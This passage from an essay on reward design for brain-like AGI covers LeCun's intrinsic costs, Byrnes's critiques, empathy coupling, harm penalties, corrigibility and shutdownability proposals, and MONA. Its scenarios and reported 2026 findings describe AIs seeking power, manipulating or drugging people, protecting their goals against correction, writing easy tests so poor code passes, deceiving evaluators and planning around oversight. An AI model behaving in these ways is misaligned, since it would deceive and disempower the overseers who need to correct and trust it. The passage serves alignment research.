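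*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up and down. Both mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities to manage, they often did well for a while and then drove one far past its target. By the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 per step to a quantity that was already more than 10,000 above its target of 100. For one such step, it received 325 points for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000 for excess.

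A model that was good at maximizing its score would have stopped at the limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier moves or defaulting to treating more as better. Both models are old, and the study reports no overall failure rate. A brain-like AGI would learn from the penalties instead of reading about them in a prompt, so it might not fail in this way. The test mainly shows that an AI told about a limit may still exceed it.

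### LeCun's list of drives

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives one of the most explicit lists of drives for an AI loosely modeled on the brain. An "intrinsic cost" module measures the agent's discomfort as a single number, and the agent tries to keep the total low over the long run, so a low cost works like a high reward. The cost could fall when a legged robot stands up, has a full battery, meets something new, or affects the world through its actions. It could rise when the robot is near extreme heat or wielding a dangerous tool.

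LeCun adds some social drives. The agent would find it rewarding to be near people, interact with them, receive their praise and perceive their joy, and unpleasant to perceive their pain. He wants the module to be hardwired and unchangeable, so that the agent can't drift toward bad behavior.

This design is better in one respect than the planner described at the start, because the module can also score situations that the agent only predicts. If the agent considered driving off with the ice cream truck, it could apply its hardwired costs to the predicted result instead of relying entirely on V. If the costs are right, this should catch some bad plans that resemble nothing in the agent's experience.

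Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that hunger, pain and curiosity all give an agent reasons to seek control. If the agent suspects that people might not recharge it, it could sweet-talk them into doing so or, better for the agent, get into a position to recharge itself without permission. People also feel hunger and pain, and make good colleagues if others treat them well, but Byrnes attributes this to their social drives. He argues that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but kindness toward them doesn't make them kind in return because they lack the usual social drives.

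LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how a programmer would carry them out. People watch video of what the robot sees and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are nearby people experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of people?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

A network learns to predict the ratings, and the programmer then freezes the network and puts it inside the module. The first four ratings count in the robot's favor, and the last counts against it.

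Suppose the AI straps people to beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. The first four ratings are all 10 and the pain rating is 1, its minimum, so nothing could score higher. With equal weights and pain subtracted, the total is 39. An ordinary dinner party might get 10, 6, 10 and 2, with 1 for pain, for a total of 27. Byrnes doesn't claim that the AI would certainly want to drug people this way, for the same reason that he himself isn't trying to get heroin, but he guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely.

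The agent could also exploit errors in its own module, much as it could with a reward model trained on ratings. Byrnes imagines that it enjoys watching films of happy people, begins to make its own, and discovers that certain odd textures make them extremely pleasant to watch because the frozen network happens to give those textures a huge score. Since the network was frozen to prevent drift, this error is permanent. LeCun's module would receive the agent's understanding of a scene instead of raw video, so it might be able to tell a film from a real person. That would help with the films but not with the heroin, which gives real people real pleasure. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's design that might answer some of Byrnes's objections.

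LeCun later developed the idea under the name "objective-driven AI". The agent would plan to complete the tasks people give it, but only through actions that satisfy hardwired "guardrail" objectives. In August 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, added many simple ones, such as not running people over, and compared them to animal instincts. A guardrail is stronger than a penalty because an agent can't make up for breaking it by doing the task unusually well. A programmer could probably write the guardrail against running people over, since cameras can detect a person in front of a vehicle. But LeCun only names empathy and submission, without saying how to code them, so the problem Byrnes identified remains unsolved.

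### Smiles and mothers

The idea of rewarding signs of happiness is older than LeCun's paper. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hardwire what these machines had learned as the basic emotions of more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded for human happiness.

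Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a superintelligent machine with such a reward might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recognizer more accurate than any person, which wouldn't mistake a molecule for a face.

Hibbard's answer deals with counterfeit smiles, but an agent could also force people to smile. Nick Bostrom pointed out that an AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyze their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the goal forbade interfering with the muscles, the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Making happiness itself the goal would be closer to what people care about, but the AI could then put electrodes in their pleasure centers.

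Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people should build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it will still care about them when it is much smarter than they are. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He also said he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

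Hinton's example is evidence from human psychology that the strong can care for the weak despite a large difference in ability, but it leaves most of the reward function unspecified. A mother's care depends on hormones and on cues such as her baby's cry, and researchers would have to find out which of these matter for a machine without a body. She also cares mainly about her own child and may be fierce toward anyone who threatens it, so a programmer would have to decide whom the AI should care for. Parents also overrule their children. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

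### Sharing a partner's hunger

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a very small version of what Hinton wants, in which one agent's reward depends on another's need. The simulation is based on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. One agent has food, and its partner doesn't. Each has either high or low energy. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and stays low until the agent eats. At each step, the agent with food can either eat or pass food to its partner. The simulation starts over if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

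An agent rewarded only for its own energy rarely passed any food to its partner. Yoshida and Man then let it see its partner's energy, but it still didn't share. It shared food when they added half of the partner's drive to its own, and the pair then survived much longer.

Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low energy. Passing food to a partner with low energy reduces the partner's drive by about 2.94, and the coupling credits half of that, 1.47, to the agent that gave up the food. An agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which raises its own drive by 0.29 on average. Helping is therefore clearly worthwhile with the coupling. Without it, passing food only raises the agent's expected drive, and learning more about its partner doesn't change that.

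An agent that had the coupling but couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately. When it could also see its partner's energy, it passed food mostly when its partner needed it. The same pattern appeared when the agent had to carry the food along a strip. In a two-dimensional field where agents could have accidents, an agent with the coupling fetched food for a partner that couldn't move.

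In a more realistic version, the agents couldn't read each other's energy directly. Each showed an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The agent learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied this to its partner's expression. On the strip, pairs with the coupling lasted between 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for pairs without it. To Yoshida and Man's surprise, pairs with the coupling lasted more than 1,100 steps on average even when the agent had never learned to read expressions, so an agent can be helpful without understanding its partner's condition accurately.

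This is good experimental evidence that an agent can know about a need and be indifferent to it. It is weaker evidence that coupling would make a capable AI kind, because these agents could affect each other only by passing food. Under the same formula, a more capable agent could reduce its drive in other ways. The simulation restarted whenever either agent failed, so the code never had to handle a missing partner. If a programmer set the partner's share of the drive to zero when there was no partner, feeding a partner with low energy would reduce the agent's drive by 1.47, but killing that partner would reduce it by 1.50.

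The agents also had identical bodies, so the agent could learn from its own expressions what its partner's meant. A machine can't learn what a human frown means by monitoring its own battery level, so its builders would have to train it on human judgments of faces, as in Byrnes's version of LeCun's plan.

### Detecting and believing

A hand-written rule responds to what a detector can pick up, whereas human sympathy responds to what a person believes. Someone who knows that a friend has just come from a funeral feels sorry for them even if they are smiling, but a smile detector would count the smile as happiness.

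Byrnes illustrates the difference in *Reward Function Design* with a spider. The genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but nothing can directly detect a spider that is nearby and out of sight. If the displeasure came only from the detector, people would feel better when they closed their eyes, and they would soon learn to do that. Byrnes thinks they stay uneasy because their Thought Assessors trigger the innate reaction when a thought is similar enough to seeing a spider. He thinks sympathy works the same way, so people feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away. An AI whose reward came only from a camera that detected distress could raise its score by pointing the camera somewhere else.

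A reward that responds to beliefs must also apply to the right beings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people innately recognize other people by faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. From these cues, sympathy reliably extends to family members but not to bacteria, while people and cultures differ about flies. An AGI might wrongly ignore human welfare or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A reward that depended on faces alone could easily produce both mistakes, since teddy bears have faces and an AGI can't see the faces of people who email it.

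If builders solved all this, an AGI would have accurate beliefs about everyone's feelings and find their pleasure rewarding, so it would have no interest in fake smiles. Byrnes argues that it would still be ruthless, because sympathy by itself amounts to wanting the world to contain as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. Like any other long-range goal, this one gives an agent reasons to seek power. The best plan might be to put everyone on heroin drips, with or without their consent, or to kill them and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. People would object to the drips, but the AGI would weigh their objections only as displeasure, which the drug would end. Unlike in LeCun's plan, the drips would not depend on an error in the reward.

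Byrnes says this wouldn't be the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would reject it. The argument is theoretical and concerns an agent with no other strong motive. People who feel sympathy seldom behave this way, and he credits much of this to Approval Reward, which makes them care about respecting other people's preferences.

A builder who didn't know how to write Approval Reward might try rewarding the agent for keeping people's happiness at a set point, as Yoshida and Man did with energy. Once everyone was at the set point, the agent would gain nothing by drugging them. But it would have a reason to sedate anyone who was overjoyed and to cheer up anyone who wanted to grieve.

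## Mixing, switching off and correcting rewards

Developers would probably add several of these rewards together, watch what the agent did, and then change the weights or the rewards themselves.

### The usual sum

A typical combined reward is

R = e + βi − λc,

where e is the task reward, i is the curiosity bonus and c is a measure of harm, such as the force of a collision. The programmer chooses the weights β and λ, which set how much curiosity and harm count.

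Curiosity usually has less influence as training goes on, because most bonuses shrink as the agent's surroundings become familiar and programmers often reduce β as well. They might need to because the random pixel yields a prediction-error bonus of 0.25 per step forever, which is worth 250 in total if γ is 0.999. With β at 1, an agent does better staring at the pixel than finishing a task worth 100, but lowering β to 0.01 makes staring worth only 2.5. An agent that started with β at 0.01 might never explore enough to discover the task reward, so programmers start with a high β and lower it.

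The best schedule varies from task to task. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained a family of policies with different curiosity weights and discount factors, and a controller learned to choose whichever scored best at each stage. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set.

Setting β to zero doesn't immediately remove an agent's taste for novelty, because V still reflects past bonuses. Suppose V assigns a value of 1 to investigating a strange noise. Without the bonus, investigating earns no reward, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the value falls to 0.5 after one investigation and 0.25 after two. The taste fades only if the agent keeps investigating and the developers keep updating V after they switch off the bonus.

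### The price of harm

Suppose a plan brings a task gain of 100 and does 10 units of harm. With a harm weight λ of 20, it scores 100 − 200 = −100, and the agent rejects it. Later the agent becomes more capable and finds a plan that gains 1,000 and does the same harm. The new plan scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, so the agent accepts it, even though its aversion to harm hasn't changed.

The weight sets how much extra reward the agent needs before it will do harm. At 20 per unit, it will do 10 units of harm for any extra gain above 200. If it also knew a harmless plan worth 900, it would choose that one, so a more capable agent won't always do more harm. But it will whenever the harmful plan beats the best harmless one by more than 200, and a developer who tested only the weak agent would never have seen this.

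Raising λ to 200 would only postpone the problem until the agent found a plan worth more than 2,000. It would also make the agent less useful. An ordinary delivery worth 100 that does 1 unit of unavoidable harm would score −100, so the robot would not make it.

### Limits, diminishing returns and caution

A developer can set a limit d on average harm, instead of a fixed penalty weight λ, and have the learning algorithm maximize the task reward within that limit. A common way to enforce the limit is to adjust λ automatically during training. After each attempt, λ becomes λ + η(c − d), or zero if that would be negative, where c is the harm in that attempt and η sets how fast λ changes.

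Suppose the plan gains 1,000 and does 10 units of harm, the limit is 5, η is 5 and λ starts at 20. Each time the agent carries out the plan, λ rises by 25. After four times λ reaches 120 and the plan scores −200, so the agent does nothing instead. Doing nothing is harmless, so λ falls to 95, the plan scores 50, and the agent carries it out again. From then on the agent carries out the plan every other time, and harm averages exactly 5. This respects the limit, but it isn't good enough if each harm is serious, such as a broken arm.

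Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested such methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. Robots trained on the task reward alone scored well but touched many hazards. Self-adjusting weights reduced contacts to roughly the chosen limit, but also greatly reduced task reward. A more complex method, designed to stay within the limit throughout training, often exceeded it because of approximation errors.

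Another option is a concave reward, in which each additional unit of gain counts for less. Suppose the agent's score is 50 × log₁₀(gain) − 20 × harm. With 10 units of harm, a gain of 100 scores −100 as before, but a gain of 1,000 now scores −50, and the agent accepts the harm only for gains above 10,000. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a powerful enough agent will reach gains that large. A reward for gain that could never exceed 150 would rule out 10 units of harm. But if the cap applied to each plan separately, the agent could carry out a hundred plans that each did 1 unit of harm.

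*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) tested a formula of this kind, in which each further gain counts for less and each further loss for more. In small test worlds, an agent using it learned faster than one with a fixed threshold on three of four tasks and did equally well in the end. Changes in the scale of the rewards, the problem in the example of the plan worth 1,000, also affected it less.

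A reader of Byrnes's *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) proposed that the reward function estimate the uncertainty of each score and subtract, say, five standard deviations. A familiar plan estimated at 100, give or take 2, would score 90. A strange plan estimated at 1,000, give or take 200, would score 0. If the agent could reduce the uncertainty to 50 with a small, safe experiment, the strange plan would score 750. This partly answers Byrnes's worry that penalizing the unfamiliar would block new ideas. The method fails when a score is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, which can happen when a network trained on ratings scores an image unlike any it has seen.

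All these formulas also take c as given. If c comes from a collision sensor or a count of complaints, an agent can lower c without doing less harm.

### When to stop updating

Developers could also leave the reward alone and stop the agent from learning anything more from it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want. For example, someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a belief without changing their desires, while someone who tries a new activity and loves it gains a desire. A brain-like AGI must keep learning about the world to do anything important, but its developers could stop updating V. Byrnes thinks the AGI needn't lose much ability as a result, because it can do a lot by planning with its existing desires.

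He describes two bad options. If the updates continue, V fits the reward function more and more closely, including its flaws. One profitable fraud could then end the trading agent's scruple about cheating customers. If the updates stop, the scruple survives, but the agent has to apply old desires to conditions it never met in training.

Stopping training early works well in ordinary machine learning because a network tends to learn the simple, true pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that what programmers intend is simpler than the closest unintended alternative. If the agent learned to seem honest before it learned to be honest, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

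Developers could find the AGI's concept of human flourishing inside its network, set its value very high by hand, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes proposed this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it, mainly because concepts change as an agent learns. An AGI that valued corrigibility would have the same problem. Byrnes gives the example of helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist lose their faith, which might fit some of what people associate with corrigibility and conflict with the rest. A person who is unsure can imagine the case from several angles and notice how each one feels, which amounts to consulting their innate drives. An AGI without social drives has nothing comparable to consult. Byrnes doesn't know what it would do, but it might form a preference almost at random, reject every new option, or replace the old concept with new ones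 that it doesn't care about.

He thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When people judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they use their whole moral sense, so the concept seems to them to extend reliably to new cases.

An AGI might also stop the updates itself. It could edit its own learning rate or avoid experiences that would change its desires, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. Byrnes illustrates the motive with a man halfway through a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war, who will refuse a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. This resistance to change is good for the programmers if they like the AGI's desires, but it stops them from correcting the AGI if they don't. Byrnes calls it a strong default and not a certainty, since people often welcome the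 ways their desires change with age.

He first thought that pausing some updates might help make people kind. He imagined a supernatural being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens, with no chance that anyone will find out. He would refuse, and in 2025 he explained this partly by a circuit that learns about people only when they are present, and so doesn't unlearn compassion when they are absent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he wrote that he had overstated the connection. Pausing updates alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, while the aliens are protected by a reward that depends on whether he believes they are happy. If he is right, builders can't get kindness out of a task reward by choosing when to pause updates.

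In the same *Notes*, he leans toward letting the updates continue, because people already live that way and because an AGI could use foresight to protect the values it cares about. He also concedes that errors in the reward and errors in extending old desires could in theory cancel out, but nobody has given a reason to expect this.

### Wants about the future and wants about conduct

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes suggested mixing two sorts of wants. In his example, an AGI that likes paperclips checks each plan against two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and chooses a plan that fits both.

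The second idea concerns the whole course of events, not just the result. An AGI that seized control today and handed it back in fifty years would satisfy "the humans will end up in control", even though people had not remained in control. Suppose the agent scores how well a plan fits each goal from 0 to 10. Seizing the world's factories gets 10 for paperclips and 0 for human control, and running an honest paperclip company gets 7 and 9. With equal weights, the honest company wins by 8 to 5. With 90% of the weight on paperclips, seizing the factories wins by 9 to 7.2. The proposal therefore still needs a good weight, but because the scores are capped at 10, a very large number of paperclips can't outweigh everything else.

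Byrnes raised several objections himself. He said it was an important, hard and open question how the AGI would learn the two ideas and what it would do when they broke down in strange situations. He worried less that the AGI would reprogram itself to drop the second want, because a plan to do that would score badly on human control. He accepted that an AGI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them, but pointed out that people with mixed motives have invented rocket engines.

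A commenter on the essay found a subtler problem. If the AGI wants to be off whenever someone has pressed the off switch, it has an interest in whether anyone presses the switch, and might persuade people to press it or not to. People want their pressing the switch to *cause* the AGI to turn off, which is harder to write as a preference about how events go.

The mixture might not last. In an Effective Altruism Forum profile, Byrnes lists three arguments for expecting ruthless AI and calls them all "directionally valid". One of them, the internal competition argument, is that an agent's wants about the future will crowd out its other wants. He argued both sides of this in the *Notes*. An AGI that wanted universal bliss and also wanted to follow society's norms might gradually change the norms until they permitted universal bliss. But if its want about norms also covered the future, the AGI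 would notice this pattern and object to it. He concluded that the problem can be solved in principle by finding the right strength for each drive, but nobody knows what those strengths are.

Developers can write at least one reward for conduct without a theory of social drives. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a rule meant to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. The agent does the same kind of task many times, choosing a shorter or longer run each time, and the rule reduces its reward for repeating a length it has already chosen. Suppose perfect work earns 1 at either length, and each earlier run of the same length cuts the reward by 10%. Four long runs then earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while two long and two short runs earn 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. The agent does best by working well and varying the length, so it has no reason to spend effort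 on staying switched on. Simple agents in grid worlds learned to do this, but nobody has tried it on a planner that understands why its developers want it to be indifferent.

A reader of *Reward Function Design* recommended another method, a mathematical transformation that turns an ordinary goal into one that allows shutdown. The reader warned that this works only if the agent is actually trying to maximize its reward, so it would suit developers who keep updating V.

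### Train, look, change, repeat

Developers who adopt any of these schemes will test it by training an agent, watching it and correcting it, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop" in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. For the boat that circled in the lagoon, developers could add rewards for following the course or remove the targets.

He expects the loop to work only until an agent can plan around it, and he doubts that earlier failures would serve as a warning. If an agent tried to conceal something and failed, its developers would train away the behavior they had seen, think they had solved the problem and continue. He also doesn't think that catching an agent in a staged temptation would remove the underlying desire, just as punishing a prisoner for several escape attempts wouldn't make him stay in his cell once the guards were gone and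 the gate was open.

Byrnes suggests that people could withhold reward until they were sure a project had succeeded, or undo a reward's changes to the network if they regretted giving it. Both would make the agent more useful and remove the failures people could see, so companies would have little commercial reason to stop developing such agents.

One reader argued that the danger depends on when the loop fails. If it fails before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to solve the problem to make further progress. If it fails long afterward, capable AI may already have helped to solve it. The dangerous case is a failure in between, when AI can speed up the research that makes agents stronger but not the research that makes them safe.

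### Short rewards, weak agents and better overseers

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the most detailed objections in the comments on Byrnes's essay about behaviorist rewards. He pointed out that any reward covers what an agent did over some limited period, T. Training should therefore encourage a secret bid for power only if the bid increases the reward within T, and T is currently short.

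Byrnes replied that for a brain-like AGI, no such period connects the training history to the planning horizon. His ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan, which is longer than the child has been alive. This is possible because V, in the learning formula, rates a situation regardless of how long it takes to reach, so a planner can imagine a situation a thousand days away and use V to rate it. If γ is 0.999 per day, that situation keeps 37% of its value, even if no reward in training ever took more than a week to arrive. Shah's point is much stronger for today's language models. Even for those models, another reader expected T to grow to a year or more, because many valuable jobs take that long.

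A reader of Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton raised a different objection, suggesting that an agent won't come to value forcing people to give it good ratings, because while its values are forming it is too weak to succeed and is penalized for trying. Byrnes answered that a good learning algorithm keeps revising what it learned when it was weak. An AI learning chess, for example, finds out early that losing its queen is bad, and still learns later when to sacrifice it. This reply depends on V continuing to update, so the objection would be stronger if developers stopped the updates in time.

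Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about training with a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes took this to mean using AI assistants as overseers, and objected that the assistants would be imperfect and have bad motives. Shah replied that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. In his scheme, the first overseer would be a human with no intention of deceiving anyone, and each trustworthy assistant would help to oversee the next. He also accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI is flawless while the helpful ones are full of weaknesses.

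Byrnes conceded part of this and softened the essay, agreeing that good assistants might keep an agent from drifting very far toward misconduct. But he said his claim was about what the agent would want. A child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child on the ground but hard to remove the wish. In the detection example, honest work earned more reward whenever the chance of detection was above 15%, so Shah's lower bar seems reachable as long as the agent can't tell which jobs the overseers monitor poorly. Neither side has tested its view on an agent that plans as well as its overseers.

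### Approving one step at a time

Shah helped develop MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that prevents later rewards from strengthening earlier steps, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step the agent gets only the immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how promising the step looks for the future, so the long-range judgment comes from the overseer.

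Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates thorough tests at 5 and feeble ones at 2. Code that passes earns 10, and the agent's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and feeble ones always. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which averages 5 + 6 = 11 with thorough tests and 2 + 10 = 12 with feeble ones, so it favors feeble tests. MONA uses only the overseer's rating for the test-writing step, so it favors thorough ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a language model. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests so that poor code would pass, and MONA didn't.

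Byrnes's main objection is that MONA would make an agent too weak. The agent can't learn a strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, and such strategies are what Silver and Sutton hope to get from learning by experience. He also worries that an agent trained this way might develop long-range desires by accident, though he agreed with Shah that this worry justifies saying only that trouble might happen. He expects companies to give up the short-range features of current training as they compete to build more capable AI, which is a prediction about companies rather than a flaw in the method.

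Holden Karnofsky has defended the related idea of judging an AI's steps instead of its results. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he argues that if training never specifically rewards misconduct, there is a chance that misconduct won't develop. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical AI that has unmonitored internet access and the job of designing a cheaper laser sensor. He argued that its supervisors could still end up rewarding misconduct they hadn't seen.

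An agent that cares only about the reward for its current actions might be easier to live with, even if it cheats. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that separate copies of such an agent would usually not share a goal, and that people could satisfy many of them with few resources. It warns that such agents could still cause some of the catastrophes that a schemer with long-range goals could.

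### The loop at work in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's internal testing caught a bad model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October and shelved. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

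This is good evidence that developers can find serious faults before release and that at least one company will delay a product because of them. But we can't tell from it whether the loop removes bad motives or only the ones developers can detect. Both would lead to a low rate of cheating in tests, so GPT-6.2's 0.8% rate fits Byrnes's account as well as a more hopeful one.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bears more directly on his claim. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) said its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate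 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the low risk depends heavily on the models' limited abilities, and Byrnes expects those limits to disappear.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Apollo Research (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. In Byrnes's account, deliberate avoidance could do the same.

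All of these are language models, and their developers have had years of successive versions to learn from. In the *Notes*, Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AGI will be cheap to train and that there will be straightforward ways to make it far more powerful. Its developers could then run the loop quickly, but they might get through it only a few times before the agent could plan around them.

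## Whether decent behavior could arise without built-in social drives

Most children learn manners, loyalties and ideas of right and wrong from the people around them. A builder might hope that a brain-like AGI trained on human books, films and conversation would learn these too, even without any reward for caring about people.

### Learning values from culture

Jacob Cannell, who thinks a drive for empowerment explains most human wants, holds a version of this view. In discussions with Byrnes, he distinguished low-level drives such as hunger from values, meaning long-term goals such as saving the world or getting rich. He thinks people learn nearly all their values from their culture. He expects an early AGI to absorb human values too, since it won't reinvent human history. He argues that truly alien values would require an alien culture.

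Cannell even thinks people learn to want status. In his replies in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he describes an infant with a general urge to control things. The infant discovers that hidden states of its parents' minds hugely affect its life, so it tries to influence them, just as it tries to control its own limbs. Byrnes strongly believes that the desire for status is innate. But even if Cannell is right, his account explains only why a child wants to influence other people's beliefs, and a ruthless agent would want that too.

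Cannell also makes an exception for altruism, so he and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. He thinks altruism depends partly on innate circuitry that mixes other people's goals into one's own, and that builders should try to put something similar into an AGI. Without such circuitry, an AGI might adopt the human goal of getting rich but no concern for the people it cheated.

Byrnes illustrates his main objection to learning values from culture with the example of Ahmed in the ice cream queue. An observer with no social drives will copy Ahmed only if the observer already wants ice cream. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that such an observer learns only "is" (facts) and no "ought" (wishes). In terms of the learning formula, watching Ahmed improves the agent's model of the world but brings no reward. It can raise V for a new way of getting something that already has a high V, but it doesn't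 create any new goals.

Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't change this, because his feelings are facts too. Hunters and soldiers think carefully about what an animal or an enemy believes before killing it.

Watching others affects what most people want, but the effect depends on who they are watching. If someone they admire starts skateboarding, they are more likely to try it, and if someone they despise does, they are less likely to. They see the same behavior in both cases, so something else must determine whether they want to copy it. Byrnes thinks it is social drives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that Approval Reward makes people proud of following their society's norms even when nobody is watching. If he is right, culture determines which norms people learn, but social drives make them care about following them.

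One reader of *Foom & Doom 2* suggested that children absorb some things from their culture without any reward, perhaps including the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Kindness might spread the same way, as an unquestioned assumption. Byrnes replied that chicks in one experiment behaved as if hidden objects still existed, though they had never met another animal. He also pointed out that people think of the unkind option and decide against it, so they must have some motive for being kind. The reader conceded that the motives come from the steering subsystem, but still thought that early imitation might shape them.

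This reply is convincing about kindness, but it rests on everyday observation. Nobody has taken a learner without social drives, raised it among people, and observed what it came to want.

### Empathy by default

Beren Millidge (*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, 2023) proposes that concern for others could arise inside V. V rates new situations by their resemblance to old ones, and the idea of eating chocolate is much the same whoever is eating it. An agent that has learned to value eating chocolate may therefore put some value on another person eating it, and may rate that person's pain as bad for the same reason. Millidge argues that an agent with entirely separate concepts for itself and others would need at least twice as much storage and data.

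His theory predicts that people will feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and they do. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever that gave them food when it also gave another rat a painful shock. But an innate social drive could explain the rats' behavior just as well, so the experiments don't help decide between the two theories.

Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that learning separates similar things when they have different consequences. Tofu and feta look similar, and people eat both with a fork, but an adult who loves one can dislike the other. "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" also have different consequences, since my stomach fills only in the first case.

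An agent can learn to value its own chocolate but not other people's with a single set of concepts. Suppose V adds one number for "someone is eating chocolate" to another for who is eating it. The agent's own chocolate brings a reward of 10, and at first V assigns 5 to the chocolate and 5 to the agent. When the agent first sees Ahmed eat chocolate, V predicts 5, but the reward is 0. This error lowers the numbers for chocolate and for Ahmed. If the agent goes on eating chocolate and watching Ahmed eat it, the numbers settle at about 3.3 for chocolate, 6.7 for itself and −3.3 for Ahmed. Its own chocolate is then worth 10 and Ahmed's is worth 0. Using one concept of eating chocolate saves the storage that Millidge had in mind, but the agent doesn't care whether Ahmed gets any.

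Byrnes accepts that a small child who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that his argument doesn't explain why adults keep their empathy and may wince when a stranger gets punched in the stomach. His preferred theory is that the brain can tell when a thought is a simulation of someone else's feelings, and then withholds the error signal that would train the empathy away.

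In reply, Millidge agreed that strong optimization would probably remove the effect. He thinks the brain has a further mechanism that turns the signal into shared happiness for a friend or malicious pleasure for an enemy, and he sees default empathy as something that builders could strengthen. Both therefore think lasting empathy needs something extra, and a builder would have to write it. Developers could also stop updating V to preserve the early confusion between self and others, but this would preserve whatever mistakes the agent had made by then.

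An AGI might have less of this confusion between itself and others to preserve. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* argues that people's models of themselves are built from circuits that evolved to model other apes, so they feel empathy for anything they see as similar to themselves. An AGI running in a data center might not see people as similar to itself. One of Millidge's readers added that an agent could also learn the wrong lesson from others' pleasure. If it sees Ahmed enjoying chocolate, it may conclude that chocolate is good for *it*, and then compete with Ahmed for the chocolate.

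### Copying people

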